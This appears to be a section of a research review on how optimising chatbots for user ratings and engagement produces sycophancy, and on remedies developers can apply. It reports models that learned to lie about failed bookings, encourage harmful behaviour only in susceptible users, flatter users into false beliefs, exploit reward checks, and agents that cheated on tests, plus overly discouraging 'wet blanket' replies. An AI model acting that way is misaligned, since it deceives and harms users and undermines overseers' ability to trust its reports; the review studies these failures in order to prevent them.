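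Neither case makes clear what got worse. OpenAI's ordinary tests hadn't found a drop in GPT-4o's ability, and the company had no release test for the flattery that users complained about. Meta's released Maverick ranked lower than the high-ranking experimental version, but they were different models, so the gap doesn't mean that the experimental version had lost any ability.

A few testers had doubts about GPT-4o before its release, and many users complained soon after. Outsiders noticed the problem with Maverick because they could compare the downloadable model with the experimental version on Arena. If Meta had released that version, its high score would probably have attracted much less suspicion.

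Neither case isolates the effect of user approval. To isolate it, OpenAI would have had to retrain the April update without the thumbs reward, keeping the memory and data changes, and compare the two versions for sycophancy. Meta would have had to train two copies of Maverick that differed only in their use of human preferences, then compare their accuracy and usefulness. Neither company published such a comparison or said how many user judgements it had used, so the cases can't show whether more judgements would have helped or done further harm.

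## What users lose while their ratings rise

OpenAI and Meta each had evidence that people liked a model, but neither published a measure of what those people lost by using it. Other researchers have measured some likely losses, including wrong answers, worse judgement in personal conflicts and decisions that users came to regret. Most of these studies cover only one step between a high rating and a later harm, but in two of them researchers optimised a chatbot for user feedback, one with simulated users and the other with real ones.

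### Warmer answers, more mistakes

Arena voters favoured upbeat answers even when the analysis ignored formatting, so a developer who follows users' choices will probably end up with a friendlier model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how friendliness affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, with instructions to make the replies warmer but keep the facts the same. They then used the warmer replies to fine-tune GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

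The original and warm versions answered the same questions: 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 that tested whether a model would promote conspiracy theories. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in general knowledge (4.9). None of the four tests showed a rise of 10 points or more when averaged over the models, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.

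A summary for general readers by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), published under the same title, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that the claim is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss it as if it could help.

The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

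| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a remark that the user felt sad | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. But users' sadness clearly made the warm models less reliable, and sad users may appreciate a warm reply most.

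Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a standard maths test, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points below the originals' to 3 points above. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. Warm replies were also shorter than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the warm models' average rise in error rate from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm and cold examples may still have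 differed in ways other than warmth.

Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a weaker and less consistent effect, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

The study trained models to be warm using example answers rather than users' ratings, and nothing in the training rewarded accuracy. A developer who rewards both warmth and accuracy might avoid much of the loss. Messages that combine a factual question with a false belief and a strong emotion may also be fairly rare. The study's main lesson for anyone training on ratings is that changing a model's tone can also change the content of its answers, even when every training example is supposed to keep the facts intact.

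### Being told you were right

Many questions people ask an assistant have no established correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

Human replies to 3,027 general requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models at about 87%. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the act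 47% of the time.

The first and last of these rates leave out answers that took no clear side. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, though the models usually approved when they did give one.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their past and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or disapproved. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an endorsing reply than after a critical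 one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew far more about them than the model did. In relative terms, siding with users in the live chat raised their belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%.

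Participants rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the source 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A developer who compared the two models in an A/B test would probably release the endorsing one, even though it left people less willing to apologise.

Batzner and colleagues had objected that studies of sycophancy rarely ask whether people perceive the answers as flattery. In these experiments, participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the stated source, the replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Users can't mark an answer down for flattery they haven't noticed, which helps explain why ratings wouldn't expose the problem. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust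 in it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgement.

A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to people's judgements either. This is compatible with what Ibrahim and colleagues found, because the two studies changed different things. Cheng and colleagues varied the style separately from whether the reply endorsed the user, so a friendly reply could still tell someone to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, which also changed what the models claimed was true.

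The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to interpret neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from praise making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who had been right, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

The ratings also measure only intentions, recorded straight after a single session. The closest measure of behaviour was the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, although writing an apology for an experiment is much easier than making one in person. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

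### Decisions left to the assistant

People can also let an assistant decide what they believe, value or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and Sharma had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

The researchers distinguish three risks. The assistant may confirm a false belief, such as a user's conviction that the neighbours are spying on them. It may judge right and wrong for the user, for example by declaring a partner "toxic". It may also take over a personal decision, down to the wording of a message that ends a relationship. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each risk on a four-level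 scale from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with such a risk. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

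Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In about 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in about 0.018% the user had done something they seemed to regret. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

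To find out how users felt about such conversations, they applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

| What Claude influenced | Ratings where a moderate or severe risk was present | Ratings where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
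| Beliefs about the world | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal decisions and actions | Above average | Well below average |

The last column covers different conversations from the first group's, ones in which the user had returned to report the consequences, so it doesn't track how the same users' ratings changed. The pattern still makes sense. Someone who receives a finished message to send to an ex-partner has good reason to be pleased with it at first, because any problem may only show once the ex-partner replies.

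Most users who had acted on a false belief still believed it, and their ratings stayed high. Waiting longer for a rating could therefore help a developer learn about a message that the user regretted, but not about a conspiracy theory that the user now considers proven.

The evidence on ratings is only observational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who seek a verdict on their relationship may also give higher ratings in general, although the pattern was similar across subjects. The grading is imprecise too. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error could turn a moderate case into a severe one.

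Risky conversations became more common among rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that as a model makes fewer simple mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so personal conversations may make up more of the feedback. Later ratings used for training could then include a larger share of risky conversations than earlier ones, even if users' habits haven't changed.

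A reward model may not fully reflect users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a model to take over someone's judgement. They then used best-of-N to select among 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection didn't much change the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. Unlike the raw user ratings, this reward model didn't favour such answers, but it didn't discourage them either.

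### Learning which users to manipulate

A model could also learn to behave badly only towards the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before most of the studies above. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on those ratings using KTO and collected new conversations.

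In one scenario, a user asks for help booking a trip, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acts as a therapist for someone tempted by something harmful, such as taking drugs again. When every simulated user approved of being encouraged to do it, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

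Real people differ, so the researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy scenario susceptible. These users approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the other 98% approved of sound advice. Each conversation began with background on the user, which suggested that the susceptible users were easily led and the others independent. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour in susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to tell the two groups apart even when the background didn't describe anyone as gullible.

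This happens because a model earns the most approval by answering the two groups differently. Suppose susceptible users, who account for 2% of conversations, approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval in 98% of conversations, one that encourages everyone earns it in 2%, and one that gives each group what it likes earns it in all of them. KTO makes an approved reply more likely for the prompt that produced it, and the prompt includes the user's background. The susceptible users' ratings therefore change how the model answers people with similar backgrounds, while everyone else's ratings keep its other answers sound.

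This would barely change an average. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two harmful replies, even if every susceptible user received one. A standard test would produce none unless its prompts included the cues that the model has learned to use. Williams and colleagues found no difference from the original model on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity when 2% of users were susceptible.

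Two fixes only partly worked. The researchers first made ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data, which improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead, which was harder to detect.

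The study's largest weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers used a small language model to judge what a susceptible person would approve of, and they chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a few real users give such feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

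Later research supports parts of the mechanism. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, inappropriate agreement rose most when a profile of the user came directly before the message. Including conversations with a different person also raised it, but by less, so some of the increase may be a reaction to personal details in general rather than to the particular user. The researchers also found a stronger preference for agreeable answers in conversations where the user seemed less open to disagreement, though the pattern varied between datasets. A reward model that learned this difference would reward a policy for challenging open-minded users and agreeing with stubborn ones.

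In the Claude conversations, users who were in distress or strongly attached to the assistant were more likely to be at risk of handing over their judgement and to show signs of actual harm. This correlation could arise even if the model doesn't target these users, since people in a crisis have more reason to ask for direction. A direct test of Williams and colleagues' result would require training a model on feedback from real susceptible users, which neither study did.

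### Longer chats and more return visits

Some developers care more about whether people keep using their product than about whether they like each answer. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to optimise such a chatbot for engagement. They trained small reward models on what users did after each message. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies, and a reward model picked one.

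Using a reward model that predicted whether the user would reply again made conversations longer. Between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to this gain. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, although about 14 points of that came from a change in how much of the conversation the reward model could see.

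Irvine and colleagues then compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. The first predicted whether the conversation would continue. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another version, and the third predicted whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
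|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back a month later. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the size of that difference is uncertain. But a company tracking only conversation length would have chosen the weakest model for its commercial goal. Elsewhere in the study, better choices of data and settings lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

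None of these figures measures whether the chats benefited users. The researchers didn't report how users felt afterwards, whether they were less lonely, or what they would otherwise have done with the time. For an entertainment app, a longer conversation may mean that someone had more fun. The same increase in length would be harder to defend in an assistant that people use to get something done.

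Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that looked directly at the well-being of people who used AI over a sustained period. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit for psychological health or well-being. This undermines the assumption that people who keep coming back to a chatbot must be better off for it, though it isn't evidence of harm.

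### When validation is what a user needs

Agreeing with users sometimes helps them. Someone who has correctly spotted an error in a bill needs to hear that they are right, and someone whose parent has just died doesn't need a chatbot to check their facts. The studies of accuracy and judgement concentrate on cases where the user is wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often agreement helps. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing a user who asks for general advice isn't always harmful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues go further and count a strong challenge to a valid claim as an error. A developer who trained only against agreement could easily produce a model that argues with people who are correct.

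Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgement, as patients do with doctors, is ordinary and often appropriate. They also argue that when a user is in acute danger, getting them to safety should come before encouraging them to make their own decisions. Some of the high ratings in their data may come from people who wanted clear direction and were right to want it.

It is also unclear how long the measured effects last. A single live chat lowered people's willingness to repair a conflict by half a point on a seven-point scale, measured immediately afterwards. Some of them may have apologised later anyway. Repeated conversations could strengthen the effect, or people could learn to discount an assistant that always takes their side. Cheng and colleagues measured only one session, so they couldn't test these possibilities.

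Finally, evidence that an agreeable model does harm doesn't show that user ratings made it agreeable. The 11 models that endorsed users so readily had gone through many kinds of training, and the experiments didn't test which kind was responsible. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. If that also holds for commercial assistants, removing user ratings from training would leave much of the harm in place.

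## How developers can keep the benefit of user feedback

Removing user ratings from training would discard information that developers can't easily get elsewhere, such as which code suggestions people find distracting. Developers who want to keep the ratings need to know what is going wrong, because different failures need different remedies. Stopping training earlier helps when a model has drifted towards overrated answers, but it won't stop some users from preferring answers that tell them they are right.

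### Limiting optimisation pressure

Early stopping is the simplest remedy for over-optimisation. The developer saves copies of the model during training, measures the true quality of each and releases the best. The proxy reward can't identify the best copy, and developers have no gold model like the one Gao and colleagues used. They therefore need to test several copies from every run, using new human judgements or tasks with known answers.

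A KL penalty requires no judgements during training, but the developer must still decide how strong to make it. In Gao's experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality, so the researchers set it to zero in their other experiments. Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though the researchers didn't know why.

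Aouad and colleagues advise raising the divergence budget K in step with log(*pM*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the chance that a judged answer is relevant to a new prompt. Ten times as many comparisons would raise K by only log 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-N, where the divergence is roughly log N − 1, this means drawing about ten times as many answers.

The rule sets how fast the budget should grow, but not its starting value. Suppose *p* is 0.01 and the developer has a million comparisons. The theoretical ceiling on the gain stops rising once K reaches 9.9 nats. But the ranking method that Aouad and colleagues construct would cover about 1,400 answers, about 14 of them relevant to a typical prompt. Picking the best of 14 takes at most 2.6 nats, so that method would gain little from a larger budget. Also, nobody knows *p* for a real product.

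The researchers haven't tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy. An extra 2.3 nats of divergence may make little difference to reinforcement learning, which uses far more than best-of-N. For now, a developer has to find a good starting budget by experiment and can use the rule as a warning against raising that budget quickly.

Earlier researchers were more hopeful about reward-model ensembles. The developer trains several reward models and distrusts answers on which their scores differ, for instance by using the lowest score. Of the two studies that Aouad and colleagues cite, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble can expose only the mistakes that its members don't share. If the users behind the data favour answers that agree with them, every member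 will learn to favour those answers too.

Pessimism applies similar caution with a single reward model by lowering the scores of answers on which there is little data. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on ordinary reward estimates can fail while one trained on pessimistic estimates succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of answer. Pessimism should help with strange answers that nobody has judged, but it offers little protection against flattery, because users have judged flattering answers many times and often liked them.

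### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself. When a user states a false belief, training subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

*A* is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

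$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here β is the optimisation pressure, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> over the starting model's agreeing answers, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the same average over its correcting answers. The penalty is zero if *m*<sub>1</sub> is no larger than *m*<sub>0</sub>, because training then wouldn't increase agreement.

In the earlier example, raters preferred agreement 60% of the time, so every agreeing answer scored 0.405 above every correction. The penalty is then 0.405 at any optimisation pressure, which exactly cancels the reward gap, so the model still agrees in 30% of its answers. Without the penalty, it would agree in 76% at β = 5.

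When agreeing answers vary in quality, the right penalty depends on the training strength, β. In the earlier case where 15% of the agreeing answers were terrible, light training at β = 0.1 slightly reduces agreement, so no penalty is needed. The right penalty is 0.25 at β = 1 and 0.37 at β = 5. A developer who set it to 0.25 and then trained at β = 5 would get a model that agrees in 44% of its answers.

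The penalty subtracts the same amount from the score of every agreeing answer, so training still favours the better-written answers among those that agree and among those that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce. This is a strong reason to use the penalty rather than discard the ratings.

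Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. The researchers therefore also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The developer could use a language model as a judge, train a small classifier, or look for a pattern in the internal activity of the model being trained. But users often imply beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving out the evidence against it. The model being trained may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, which would be over-optimisation again with a different proxy. The developer also has to know which beliefs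 are false, because penalising agreement with true ones would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, so the general approach has some support. Neither group has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one. The minimal penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it wouldn't remove any that a model had before preference training.

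### Changing the raters or the mix of comparisons

A developer can also try to remove the bias before training the reward model. Independent raters may be less inclined to agree with a misconception than the user who holds it, but this is still a conjecture, and paying them to judge every comparison would give up the main attraction of user data. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them can create the reward gap. A developer could therefore pay independent raters to judge just those pairs, and still use users' choices for information about tone, length and relevance.

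Suppose users prefer the agreeing answer in 60 of every 100 such pairs, while careful raters with access to sources prefer it in only 5. Adding about 22 of the raters' judgements for every 100 from users brings the overall preference to an even split, if the two sets cover similar questions. The developer has to maintain this ratio as the product grows, so if the user data doubles, the paid judgements must double too, or the bias returns. The developer could instead give each paid judgement more weight, but that works less well if there are few of them, since repeated training on the same comparisons can't supply the variety of new ones.

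The extra comparisons should include cases where the user is right and the preferred answer agrees with them. If the preferred answer always corrects the user, the model could learn to correct users even when they are right.

Rebalancing the visible content of preference pairs may also miss the cause of a problem. Blank and colleagues traced most of one model's increase in sycophancy to pairs whose preferred and rejected answers came from models with different tendencies, and removing the most suspicious examples didn't help. Drawing both answers from a similar range of models seems a better precaution. The evidence is limited to a few training runs, but the change takes little extra work when a developer is already creating new pairs.

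### Asking for the rating later

When users rate an answer immediately, their rating depends on what they expect to happen next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the assistant can influence that expectation. For example, if it exaggerates a product's features, the customer is satisfied at first and discovers the problem only after taking the product home. The researchers therefore let raters see the outcome before giving feedback.

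Real outcomes can take weeks, and a developer shouldn't let people make bad decisions just to collect better ratings. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead. A language model plays a customer who talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The simulation then reveals whether the purchase met the customer's needs, and the customer compares two such experiences.

According to Liang and colleagues, the method removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulated outcome is inaccurate, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. For example, an assistant gains nothing by praising a television if the simulation is based on the television's actual features.

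In the main experiment, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 played the customers and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for much smaller assistants.

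When the assistant learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, half for each version of the assistant, and gave them ten shopping scenarios:

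| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two assistants were almost identical, so an ordinary A/B test would have given a developer no reason to choose the better one.

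This is good evidence that delayed feedback can work, but the setting suits it unusually well. The participants had a definite requirement, the assistant's replies came from a prepared set, and the simulation revealed exactly whether the product was suitable. Language models, not people, supplied all the training feedback. The effect on sycophancy outside the shop was small. On one standard test, the original model sided with users' preferences 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

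Hindsight also requires the user to recognise a bad outcome, and most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief did not. For relationship advice, a simulated outcome would largely reflect the simulator's prediction of what the other person would do.

Developers can use real long-term signals where results are easier to observe, such as whether code remains in a project. Return visits are less reliable because people may return to an assistant that flatters them, as they did during OpenAI's test of the April 2025 update. A later signal is better than a rating only if it reflects how things turned out for the user.

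### Choosing prompts and checking answers

If new data add little, a developer can be more selective. ByteDance got more from the hardest tenth of its new prompts than from larger shares, and Jin and colleagues got more from many users than from a few. Selecting prompts takes little work once a reward model has scored them. The developer should still read a sample, since a prompt may score low because it is ambiguous or unanswerable.

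Developers can replace the user's judgement with a checkable reward. For example, the user supplies a programming problem, and the developer runs tests to see whether the model's answer works. This keeps one of the most useful parts of interaction data, what people ask for, without relying on their approval. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours agreement over correctness, the check has been badly specified.

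Rewards based on automatic checks suit mathematics and code well, but few conversations have an answer that a program can check. Models can also exploit the checks, as Composer exploited Cursor's rewards. Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily make a model less sycophantic elsewhere, since OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions more often after such training. Developers therefore still have to test how the model handles opinions and personal advice.

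### Tests that can block a release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the company had measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It promised to treat both, along with problems of reliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions before release.

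This addresses the mistake of April 2025, when good ratings outweighed the testers' doubts. The drawback is that a company must sometimes delay a model its users like. A written commitment doesn't show whether the company will delay a release under commercial pressure, and a test can block a release only if someone has decided in advance what result would be unacceptable.

A test that counts only passes and failures can also miss a gradual change. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited 8,830 responses from eight variants of Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, scoring sycophancy, truthfulness and the specificity of refusals on five-point scales. The scores agreed well with those of human raters on 236 responses (a kappa of 0.78). Suppose a release test fails any response that scores four or more for sycophancy. If an update moved most responses from one to three, the failure rate would not change,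 even though the model had become noticeably more flattering.

Publications by the large developers give some idea of what they test:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance, using long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, though the ones it describes concern matters such as bypassing restrictions and misreporting work.
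- Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Slightly more of its replies were "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.
- Google's announcement of Gemini 3 said that the model "shows reduced sycophancy", according to *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026).

Anthropic's second measure is the more unusual one. A developer who tracks only sycophancy can improve a model's score by making it disagreeable, so a useful launch test needs to measure both sycophancy and disagreeableness.

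These statements can't be used to compare companies, since each company uses its own tests. Older scores at least show a change within one company. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. All three models are well behind the current ones, and a fixed set of questions can't measure how often models flatter users in ordinary use.

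User feedback can supply test questions. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations where users reported a mistake, checking whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. This use of complaints avoids rewarding a model for pleasing the person who complained. The test will still miss errors that users believed, so independent experts need to add examples of these.

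OpenAI's health tests also correct for a bias that affects raters. Longer answers have more chances to meet the scoring criteria, so the test designed for clinicians deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The adjustment lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 and GPT-5.5's from 57.2 to 51.8. GPT-5.5 loses more because its answers were about 600 characters longer. A developer could apply the same idea to user ratings by checking whether a new version still wins when its answers are neither longer nor more cheerful than the old version's.

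### AI agents that look for fixes

Once a developer has a good test, AI agents can search for training methods that improve a model's results on it. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported that an automated agent reduced sycophancy through fine-tuning. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which covered sycophancy and nine other problems.

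For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and shared the results. For sycophancy, they tried to train Qwen3.5-2B not to give in to a user's stated belief. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

In 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy, the agents trained the small model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. This approach needs no new ratings, because a model can often write such an answer if it sees the question without the user's opinion. Larger training sets didn't improve the results across the study.

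Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvement on three to five tests, where 0% meant no improvement and 100% a perfect result. A method that left any test unchanged therefore scored zero, even if it improved the others. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents scored 23% and 29%, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the problem in place.

The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models, and they mostly worked in longer conversations with an automated auditor. They beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems that people submitted ideas for. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. Part of that score was luck, as it is when a company picks the best of many models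 on a leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated on the tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In ten cases, an agent wrote training data that imitated a test's format. When agents optimised for a single test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. A company that tunes its models against its own sycophancy test should therefore keep a second test hidden from the people and agents doing the tuning.

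The same approach worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and training on about 2,400 examples brought the early version's score on an audit of all ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already had some alignment training, so the examples don't account for the whole score. Still, 2,400 examples is far fewer than the millions of ratings a large product can collect.

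This suggests that developers could use user feedback to teach a model what people find helpful and a small, carefully designed dataset to repair its sycophancy. Chen and colleagues didn't test that combination. They also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training, which a company that retrains on new ratings every few weeks would need to know. They checked general ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, so a method could have damaged other abilities.

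### A test plan for a single product

A developer can measure how much user feedback helps a product by training versions from the same checkpoint that differ only in how much user data they use and how much weight the reward gives it. The versions could use 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the available data, with weights such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Those three weights require ten training runs, because the version with no user data is the same at every weight. Repeating each run with a second random seed brings the total to twenty and shows how much the results vary by chance. If twenty runs of the full model cost too much, the developer can first narrow down the options with a smaller model.

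The developer should sample whole users, not single messages, and each smaller dataset should be part of the next larger one. The number of training steps, the prompts and the KL limit should be the same for every dataset size. Otherwise, models trained on more data might also train for longer or move further from the starting model, and the developer couldn't tell which change had affected the results.

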